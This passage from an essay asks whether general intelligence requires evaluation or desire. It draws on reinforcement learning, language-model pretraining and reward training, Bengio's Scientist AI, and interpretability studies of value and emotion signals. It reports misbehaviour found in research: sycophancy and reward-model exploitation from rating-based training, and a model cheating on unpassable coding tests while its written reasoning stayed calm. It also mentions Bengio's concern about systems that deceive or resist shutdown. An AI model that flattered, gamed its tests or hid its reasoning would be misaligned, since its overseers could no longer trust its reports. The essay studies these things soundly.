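The published pseudocode, an outline of the program, gives another reason for doubt. Man and colleagues compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer in order to stay alert. Someone who drinks beer by mistake still gets sleepy. In the pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the digit the network outputs, even when that digit is wrong. If the network misclassifies a 9 as a 4, the program merely tests a lower learning rate instead of a higher one, and rejects it if it doesn't help. Choosing which change to test by coin toss might therefore work about as well as using the digits. The random network doesn't rule this out, because its learning rate changed at random without any test of whether the changes helped.

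A better experiment would let the true digit determine the effect, so that a misreading could damage the network. Even then, the network would rank two options only by how accurate they would make it on recent images, a standard the programmers chose. This makes it an evaluator of a sort, but the standard is close to the kind of score that pretraining uses and doesn't require anything like a feeling.

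Man and Damasio also considered the danger of machines that look after themselves. They suggested giving such machines more feelings, so that the machines could understand the self-interest of others and have empathy. This is only partly reassuring, because understanding what other people feel also makes it easier to deceive them.

### Learning when nothing pays

All of these agents get their rewards from food, bodily needs or accuracy. Curious agents can learn without any such reward. They generate their own, for example when they come across something they can't yet predict. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace artificial curiosity to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who began to build it into reinforcement learning in the early 1990s.

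Singh and colleagues' second experiment shows how this can be useful. An agent lives on a grid with two boxes that it can open and that close by themselves after a while. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps, which is half of the agent's life, so nothing it does in that time can increase its fitness. For the next 10,000 steps, every closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it right after opening the box.

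Singh and colleagues searched over 54,000 reward functions for this world. The best one gave a hungry agent slightly more reward for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no apparent purpose. When the food arrived, they immediately began eating at a nearly steady rate. Agents with the best reward function based on food alone first had to learn that opening boxes was worthwhile.

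Curiosity is an evaluation because it ranks some situations above others. It may even be an evaluative desire, since it guides what the agent does and learns, although here the researchers' search selected the standard for ranking. Singh and colleagues class such rewards with food and water, which an agent finds rewarding from birth, rather than with things it learns to value because they lead to food. They suggest that animals evolved to enjoy play and exploration because these helped their ancestors reproduce.

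The box-openers are curious in only a narrow sense. They are rewarded for opening boxes, not for finding out what is inside, and the reward doesn't fade as the boxes become familiar. An agent rewarded for encountering the unpredictable has a more general curiosity, but it can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, which it will never learn to predict. It would need a better way to rank what to explore, such as by how fast its predictions are improving.

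By contrast, the animals that learned to predict their own sensations got no reward for surprising or informative experiences and didn't seek them out. They learned from whatever they sensed while looking for food. So an agent can learn without external reward either because it has an internal reward or because its learning doesn't use reward at all, and only the second kind counts against the acquisition claim.

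### From small worlds to general intelligence

Every evaluator in these experiments runs on an ordinary computer, so building one doesn't require a living body. Defenders of the biological claim can reply that these aren't real evaluators because nothing matters to the agents. But the evaluators still guide learning, which is what the acquisition claim is about.

The harder problem is that the simulated worlds are small. Batali and Grundy's worlds have 16 states, and Singh and colleagues' grids have 36 squares. In worlds this small, an evaluator can help greatly without being necessary, because a programmer could write down the right behaviour. The design of the learner can also matter more than whether evolution has shaped its evaluator. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's simulations, creatures that used rule lists and only learned outlasted creatures that used neural networks and both learned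 and evolved.

Abrantes and colleagues argued in 2020 that human-like machines will come from simulated worlds with problems like nature's, because evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. They point out that eyes evolved independently at least fifty times, and hope that similar problems would likewise lead to similar minds. This is a reasonable case for trying such simulations, but it doesn't rule out other ways to build human-like machines.

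To test the acquisition claim directly, researchers would have to train a system with an evaluator until it could solve problems in many unfamiliar domains, then train another the same way without one. Simulated foragers are much too limited for this. Language models are better suited, because they learn a great deal in pretraining before they receive any reward.

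## What language models learn from text and what they learn from reward

### What pretraining alone can do

GPT-3 is the cleanest example of a model trained only on text, because OpenAI announced it in 2020, before companies trained their chatbots with rewards and before the web filled with text that chatbots had written. It had learned only to predict the next token, but it could translate, answer trivia questions and add two-digit numbers. It often did better at a new task when the prompt included a few worked examples, even though its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed the same. It could also use a made-up verb in a sensible sentence when given the definition.

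Later base models, meaning models that have only been through pretraining, are much stronger. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 87% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects ranging from law to physics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a far smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On its first attempt, the model solved 71% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, but only 10% of 120 harder problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

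These scores may partly reflect reward training. Recent training text includes answers that reward-trained models wrote, so a new base model may pick up some effects of reward by imitation. GPT-3 avoids this problem, but it was much less capable.

Base models are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system can't get far without evaluation. They have learned something about nearly every subject and can adapt to new tasks. But if general intelligence means matching a well-educated adult, they arguably fall short, because they are unreliable on problems that take many steps. The acquisition claim could therefore still be true if reward supplies that reliability.

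### Whether prediction error is a kind of reward

Another defence of the acquisition claim is that pretraining already uses reward. In his interview with Sutton, Patel compared early pretraining to reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, since the model predicts a token and then receives the actual one. Heylighen likewise describes a successful prediction as feedback that strengthens the connections that produced it.

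The mathematics is on their side up to a point. Leaving out some technical refinements, each training step changes the weights in this direction:

Pretraining: ∇ log p(x)

Reward training: A × ∇ log p(y)

Here x is text written by a person, and y is an answer written by the model. The gradient ∇ log p is the change in the weights that most quickly makes that text more probable. The advantage A measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other answers. Pretraining is therefore equivalent to reward training in which people write all the answers and every answer gets an advantage of 1.

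Training on text scores every passage by the same rule, how accurately the network predicts its words, so it does not rank passages by their worth. It adjusts the network to predict a crank's letter in the same way as a page of Darwin. The network learns to assign higher probability to the words Darwin wrote than to other words, but only because they are more accurate predictions.

Engineers usually discard spam and other low-quality pages before training, which has the same effect in the formula as giving those pages an advantage of 0. Human judgments about what is worth reading therefore shape nearly every base model. This filtering supports only the weaker version of the acquisition claim, that someone must evaluate, though not necessarily the learner.

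### What reward adds

The best-known test of reward training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek usually had its models imitate worked solutions before giving them any rewards, but for the model it called R1-Zero it skipped that stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks every answer. A mathematical answer must match the known result, and code must pass a set of tests. The model also gets a reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.
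3. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The comparison in step 3 uses this formula:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the reward for format. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers are right. If all 16 are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

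After 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The model had also started to write much longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek hadn't directly rewarded these habits, so they presumably spread because they led to right answers.

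Zhang and colleagues trained smaller models by a similar method. The table shows how often each model was right on a single attempt.

| Model | Test | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 71.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 89.3% |
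| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 46.2% | 59.3% |

The DeepSeek model improved by far the most, but it was also much larger and could write answers several times as long, so the table doesn't show why.

### New abilities or better odds

Reward training might improve a model by teaching it to solve new problems, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Reward-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. On one set of problems, a base model with 128 attempts solved about 9% more than its reward-trained version. They also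 found that as reward training went on, success on the first attempt rose while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear AIME case. The base models also caught up in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

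These results suggest that the base models had already learned from text alone much of the reasoning that reward training brings out, which counts against the acquisition claim. But a base model that produces one right answer among a thousand wrong ones is useful only if something picks out the right one, and in this test the checking program did that. The results therefore give the use claim some support. Reward training moves part of this selection into the model, which then produces the right answer more often without a checker.

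To find where the selection happens, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its reward-trained version side by side on the AIME problems. They let the base model write the answer, but used the reward-trained model's choice whenever the two favoured different next tokens. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reward training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the improvement.

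The 4% figure understates the influence of reward training, because each borrowed token changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, and the reward-trained model had to run at every step to identify where the two models disagreed. The mixture kept more of the base model's variety, and within 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model.

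Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give a reason why reward alone may not extend the range of problems a model can solve. If every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. To address this, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to a few of them, and then returned to reward training. They repeated this three times with five models. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points.

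This is a good reply to the view that reward training can't help a model go beyond what its base model can do. It supports the acquisition claim less well, because the model got the new methods from solutions it was given to imitate, and reward then made them reliable. Yue and colleagues also found that models gained new patterns of reasoning by imitating a stronger model.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward can create new abilities without a teacher, by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. The base model could in principle have produced that solution, but so rarely that it seems reasonable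 to call this a new ability.

Most of these experiments used small models and fairly short training. They show that training with reward can mostly sharpen what a model has learned from text, but they don't show that this is all such training can do when companies use much more of it.

### Ratings, principles and checkers

Developers also use rewards to teach models how to behave. These rewards can be based on people's ratings, written principles or an automatic check.

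The network that turns ratings into scores is called a reward model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook. A common formula says how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The reward model learns to give scores that fit the choices raters made.

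Ratings can teach things that are hard to put into rules, such as tact. But raters like agreement and praise, so models learn to flatter. Heylighen links this flattery to cases where chatbots encouraged people's delusions. A model can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. When DeepSeek trained R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, it used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them led to this exploitation. DeepSeek also got 66,000 of its comparisons from another language model, so the preference scores were partly based on a model's estimate of what people like.

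Written principles make the standard for judging answers easier to inspect. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers using a list of principles, rewrites them, and trains on the new versions. A model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replace human ratings. The principles can conflict, as honesty and kindness sometimes do, and a vague one leaves the decision to the model that applies it, whose misjudgments then become part of the training.

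The method works only because the model has already learned a lot about values from text. It couldn't apply a rule against causing harm without having learned something about what harms people. In Heylighen's example, a model that has to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "morally wrong". But a base model will also finish a villain's speech in character. It has learned what people approve of, and further training determines how much this knowledge affects its answers.

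Flattery doesn't earn a model any reward from an automatic checker. But *SARL* (2026) points out that checkers need a clear right answer, which many kinds of work don't have. A eulogy, for example, can't be graded against an answer key. Checkers also miss whatever their designers left out. R1-Zero's checker covered only the answer and the format, so the model's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly worse at solving problems.

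Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks training on checkable problems can also make models narrow. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He said a classmate who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He suspects that companies make models narrower by choosing training problems that resemble the public tests they want to score well on.

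### Text or experience

Sutton thinks starting with text is the wrong approach. He told Patel that a language model has no "right thing to say", because nothing in its training defines one. A reinforcement learner can check what it has learned, because the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton also said that language models don't make real predictions about the world, because they don't change when something unexpected happens.

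By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he objects that their weights never change once people are using them. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. He says engineers could work out how to do this and generate training data, but it would be better if the drone could learn from its own flights.

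Much of this has little to do with goals. Sutton told Patel that an agent needs a way of choosing actions, a value function, a sense of its present situation, and a model of what its actions lead to. He said the model is "not learned from reward". The agent learns it by acting and seeing what happens, and reward is a small but crucial part of what it covers. So even on Sutton's account, an agent gets most of its knowledge from prediction. He objects to language models partly because they predict what people write instead of the consequences of their own actions. A system without goals could keep updating its weights and learn the consequences of actions it took at random, but it would learn slowly, like the mice on caffeine that came across their food by accident.

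Defenders of learning from text have a strong case, because people have already done an enormous amount of trial and error and written down the results, including many of the failures. To predict this record well, a model has to learn more than which words go together. In Sutskever's example, a model that predicts the name at the end of a detective story has to work out who committed the crime.

Humans also depend on what others have learned. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to find a seal, catch it and prepare the meat safely, so each generation starts by copying its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He may be right that it is a small part of what the brain does, but general intelligence includes mathematics and engineering, which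 squirrels, his favourite example, cannot do.

Training on text also lets a model produce some correct answers for reward to reinforce. R1-Zero could learn from its successes because its base model already solved some of the problems. A network with random weights would produce gibberish every time, so every advantage would be 0. Patel put this point to Sutton, who replied that starting from human knowledge is fine in principle but has always worked out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to it. So far, R1-Zero looks like a counterexample.

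In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a better argument against relying on text: it can't contain what nobody has discovered. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People had to test such ideas against the world to get beyond them. Silver and Sutton warn that without such tests an agent will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their best example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

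AI systems have since gone far beyond the Olympiad. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A system that could only repeat its training text couldn't have done this. But developers train systems like Claude on text and then with rewards, so the proof doesn't show which kind of training made it possible. Some of the judgment about what was worth trying also came from Alpöge, who guided the approach until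 "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To separate the effects of text and reward, a developer would have to give one copy of a base model reward training and another copy the same amount of extra training on text, then test both on open problems.

Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions. At present, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would come from people who had eaten the cake. This should allow an agent to discover recipes that the expert would have rejected. Likewise, a health assistant that learns from its user's sleep and heart rate should be able to discover advice that an expert would have rejected.

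But the world doesn't label its signals as rewards. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, asks which observations should count as rewards and which should take priority when they conflict. For example, a runner's training plan may improve her resting heart rate but ruin her sleep. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could correct the network over time. The post objects that they don't explain how this would work. Even if it did work, the user would still provide the final standard. The agent would evaluate constantly, but this wouldn't show that it needed desires of its own.

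### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever suggests that people have something language models lack. He told Patel about a man, possibly Damasio's patient Elliot, who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever concluded that emotions may act as a kind of value function, built in by evolution, that tells people how they are doing long before they see the result.

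In the simplest kind of reward training, a model may take thousands of steps before a checker grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then. The grade then applies equally to every step, good or bad. A value function would score the attempt along the way, so the model could learn to avoid a hopeless approach after a thousand steps, without waiting for the final grade. A chess player who loses a queen can similarly tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

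This is a plausible account of what emotions do, but Sutskever doesn't think intelligence depends on it. He said that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. R1-Zero is evidence for this, because DeepSeek trained it by comparing finished answers with each other, without a separate value function. Similarly, the agents in Singh and colleagues' simulations could have managed without their inborn dislike of thirst if they had lived longer.

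When Patel asked whether a model could pick up a value function from text, Sutskever said it could, but that this wasn't certain. People often write about plans that are going well or badly, so learning the signs of each would help a model predict such writing. The model could then recognise a hopeless approach in its own work, if something led it to check.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the clearest proposal for building intelligence without goals. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. They worry that a very capable system with goals might deceive people or resist being switched off to achieve those goals. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain the world without trying to change it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

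The system would have two parts. One would propose theories that could explain the available data. The other would answer questions by weighing the theories according to how probable they are:

P(answer) = Σ P(theory) × P(answer if the theory is true)

Suppose there are two theories of why a bridge is vibrating, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The first gives a 90% chance that the bridge will survive a storm, and the second gives 20%. The system would answer that the bridge has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% chance of surviving. It wouldn't prefer that the bridge survive, and it wouldn't hide the second theory to reassure anyone. It would also treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than learning to say such things itself.

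Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the system as a safeguard against harmful actions by other AIs. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the chance was too high. People would decide what counted as harm and how much risk to accept.

One objection is that scientists also choose which questions to ask, which seems to require a sense of what is worth knowing. Part of this choice can be reduced to prediction. The system could calculate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty on average, and researchers could run the most informative one. But this calculation doesn't measure importance. Finding out whether a new drug works provides one bit of information if the drug is as likely to work as not, and so does looking under the sofa to see whether a lost coin landed heads up. Someone has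 to care about sick people, or have instructions from someone who does, to see that the drug trial matters more.

The system would also face the frame problem, because it couldn't consider every theory. It could start with the most probable ones and stop at a time limit its designers had set, without treating any outcome as better than another.

If Scientist AI works, it will be strong evidence that a system can acquire and use general intelligence without evaluative desire. It would still depend on people to choose its questions, so it wouldn't refute the use claim for evaluation. It also might not stay free of goals for long, because anyone could repeatedly ask it which action would most likely make them rich and let its answers control a bank account.

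## Signs of evaluation inside language models

Bengio's system would estimate how likely outcomes are without preferring any of them. Today's chatbots were not built to be neutral like this, and researchers have started to look inside them for signals that mark some outcomes as better than others. As a language model reads, each layer of the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these numbers, find out what they vary with, and test whether changing them changes the model's behavior.

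### Neurons that predict success

For a model that gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a state is just the chance of getting the answer right from there. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for activations that carry this number. They had some reason to expect them, because a system that usually chooses well must contain some information about value, as the formula for soft-optimal experts suggests. Their method has four steps:

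1. The model answers a set of problems, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The researchers train a probe, a small separate network, to predict the mark from the activations in one layer. The probe learns by temporal-difference learning, so its estimate after each token also has to agree with its estimate after the next.
3. They find out which of the layer's numbers the probe gives the most weight, and disconnect the rest.
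4. They test the reduced probe on new problems, before the model has written any of its answer.

The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of a layer's numbers as with all of them. Xu and colleagues call these few "value neurons", though each is only a position in the layer's list of numbers. In the model they used for their main experiment, 1% of a layer is about 36 positions.

The probe's forecasts are only modestly accurate. Given a problem that a model will get right and one that it will get wrong, the probe scored the first higher 67% of the time on average across four models and two sets of problems, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 52% for the models' stated confidence and 62% for question length. Xu and colleagues chose the number of neurons that worked best in each case, which slightly inflates the probe's result. In a separate test at the end of the answer,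 the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model uses these neurons by silencing them, or setting them to zero while the model works. They did this one layer at a time in a Qwen model that had learned mathematics from rewards, and compared the effect with that of silencing the same number of other neurons. With no neurons silenced, the model solves 75.2% of the problems in MATH500.

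| Layer | Value neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Neurons that an existing method rates as important silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Silencing value neurons in layer 2 also cut the model's score on easier mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, but hardly affected recall of facts. Scores on two sets of trivia questions went from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

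Answer length might explain the difference instead. A trivia answer takes a few words, while a solution to a hard mathematics problem can take hundreds of tokens, so minor damage to the model has many more chances to ruin the solution. If the damage had a 0.1% chance of causing a ruinous error at each token, the model would complete a 10-token answer without one about 99% of the time, but a 700-token answer only about half the time.

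Xu and colleagues mention two other possible problems. A probe trained on a different batch of answers might pick out different neurons, and the value neurons may overlap with positions where the numbers are unusually large, in which case silencing them would disrupt the network regardless of what they represent. They used four methods to find such positions in layer 2, and silencing those positions did much less damage than silencing the value neurons, but they still call their evidence preliminary. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results.

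The researchers also found neurons that roughly follow the prediction error. One of them becomes more active when the model reaches a key step in a solution and less active when it makes a mistake. When the researchers used a probe of this kind to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The signal can therefore improve reasoning, but the researchers' program did the choosing, so the experiment doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal to choose.

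Reward training doesn't seem to have created the value neurons. When Xu and colleagues compared a base model with each of two reward-trained versions, roughly 44% of the top 1% of neurons in one model were also in the top 1% in the other, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

A system can track its chance of success without preferring to succeed, just as a bookmaker can estimate each team's chances accurately without caring who wins. The estimate becomes part of an evaluation if the system uses it to favour one option over another, for example if a model drops an approach because its value neurons have become less active. One informative test would be to ask a model for convincing wrong answers, like those in a multiple-choice exam. Neurons that still responded to the right answer would be tracking correctness, while neurons that responded to a convincing wrong answer would be tracking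 success at the task, which is closer to evaluation.

The effect of silencing the value neurons also looks unlike a loss of motivation in people. KD kept a normal IQ after strokes left him indifferent to money, whereas a model with these neurons silenced can no longer solve the problems. Nobody has shown that silencing them removes an inclination to try.

### Emotion concepts and choices

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for signals closer to liking and disliking in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. To get a pattern for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.

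The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentions taking some Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the dose changes between messages. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern gets stronger and the "calm" pattern gets weaker.

Sofroniew and colleagues then listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in every possible pair. They asked about each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. From the answers they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

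The emotion patterns predicted these scores. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" pattern more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). To test whether the patterns influence the choices, the researchers steered the model by adding a pattern to its activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to 77%. Across the 35 emotions they tried, the patterns that best predicted the choices also tended to shift them most.

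Steering of this kind may work like advertising. A brewery that films its beer on a sunny beach changes how the beer seems without giving anyone a new desire. Likewise, adding "blissful" to the words "format data into tables" may make the activity seem pleasant. But advertising only works on people who already tend to choose pleasant things, so the model must have some tendency to choose what it represents as pleasant. That tendency could be a desire or part of predicting what a cheerful assistant would answer.

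The patterns also affect what the model does when nobody asks about its preferences. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model's attempts failed, and peaked when the model considered cheating. Adding the pattern made cheating more common, and the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

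Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotional state that lasts the way hunger lasts until the next meal. The activity patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's afterwards. The model could still keep track of the assistant's mood by attending to earlier tokens.

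This matters less for desire than it might seem. A woman who wants to learn the piano still wants to while she is asleep or thinking about something else. Her desire is mostly a standing tendency to notice pianos, envy pianists and look up teachers. A model's desire could likewise be stored in its weights and show only when something relevant came up. But the emotion patterns would also behave as they do if the model had no desires and only kept track of everyone else's.

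### Good and bad in open models

Outsiders can't examine Claude's activations, but anyone can download an open model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, using choices instead of stories. They repeatedly had each model choose between two tasks, calculated how strongly it favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict this from the activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the models' preferences at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

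In Gemma, the pattern also controlled the choices. When the researchers added it to one task's description and subtracted it from the other's, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better. A pattern that predicts choices may therefore not cause them, although Qwen's different design may also have interfered with the method.

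Gilg and colleagues then told Gemma to play an evil character. The pattern was weaker for harmful tasks than for harmless ones when Gemma played its usual helpful assistant, but stronger for the harmful tasks when it played the evil character. The pattern therefore seems to track what the current character favours rather than one fixed standard.

Steering has another complication. If it makes a model write more cheerfully, the model may later choose by rereading its own cheerful words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a way to rule this out:

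1. A model writes short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, without any steering.
2. The researchers run the same passages through the model again. While it processes the passages about one zone, they add a pattern that they extracted from happy or unhappy writing.
3. They switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

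The words are identical whichever pattern the researchers add. Only the intermediate results that the model saves as it reads, to avoid reprocessing the text, are different. Yet in five of the seven models, happy steering clearly made the model favour that zone and unhappy steering the other one, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Random patterns had much smaller effects.

This resembles the experiment in which mice came to prefer the place where they had received morphine, but a mouse presumably wouldn't come to like a room because another mouse had been given morphine there. Steering passages about visits by a woman called Maya moved the model's own choice just as much as steering passages about its own visits. The model also expected Sam, who had never been to either zone, to choose the same way. The steering seems to make the model represent the zone itself as good for anyone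 who might go there.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) may point to a more personal kind of evaluation. As Berg and Kaiser describe it, the paper identifies a pattern in 25 open models that responds to harm aimed at the model but not at the user. Models steered with this pattern can press a button to remove it, though doing so makes their work somewhat worse.

Berg and Kaiser ran a similar test on one model, OLMo-2-32B, by giving it a tool that cancels steering without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong unhappy steering, 7% under random steering and 4 to 5% under happy steering. It rarely used another tool to give itself happy steering. This looks like an aversion to the unhappy steering, and it is some of the better evidence that a model acts on an evaluation of its own state. But a model may also cancel the steering without any aversion, because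 its gloomy reports suggest that something is wrong with its settings.

Berg and Kaiser also compared OLMo at different stages of training. The base model already had the happy and unhappy patterns in almost their final form, but they hardly influenced which zone it chose. Their influence was still small after the model had learned to imitate good answers, and it grew mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one that raters preferred and one they rejected. The model seems to have learned to represent good and bad from text, and to choose accordingly from training on preferences.

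Research on mazes also suggests that pretraining supplies the representation. *How's it going?*, by Andy Han, summarises his study with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, in which models moved through mazes made of emoji. A ruler earned a reward and a card index earned a penalty. These emoji were chosen because neither has much emotional meaning. After training, the models' internal pattern for punished moves lined up with their patterns for negative emotions. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made models more negative about themselves, less certain and more likely to refuse. It had similar effects on models that had never seen the mazes, so the pattern existed before the maze training.

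The conference abstract *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that most of these effects also appeared when models learned the maze from examples instead of rewards. Evidently, training on examples can also make use of a general sense of things going well or badly.

### How well the preferences hold together

If a model wants some things more than others, its choices should be consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 models in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model had to choose which of two outcomes it preferred. The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order, because models sometimes pick whichever option comes first.

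They then looked for a single scale that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot's average score is 1, a coffee mug's is 0, and each score has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time.

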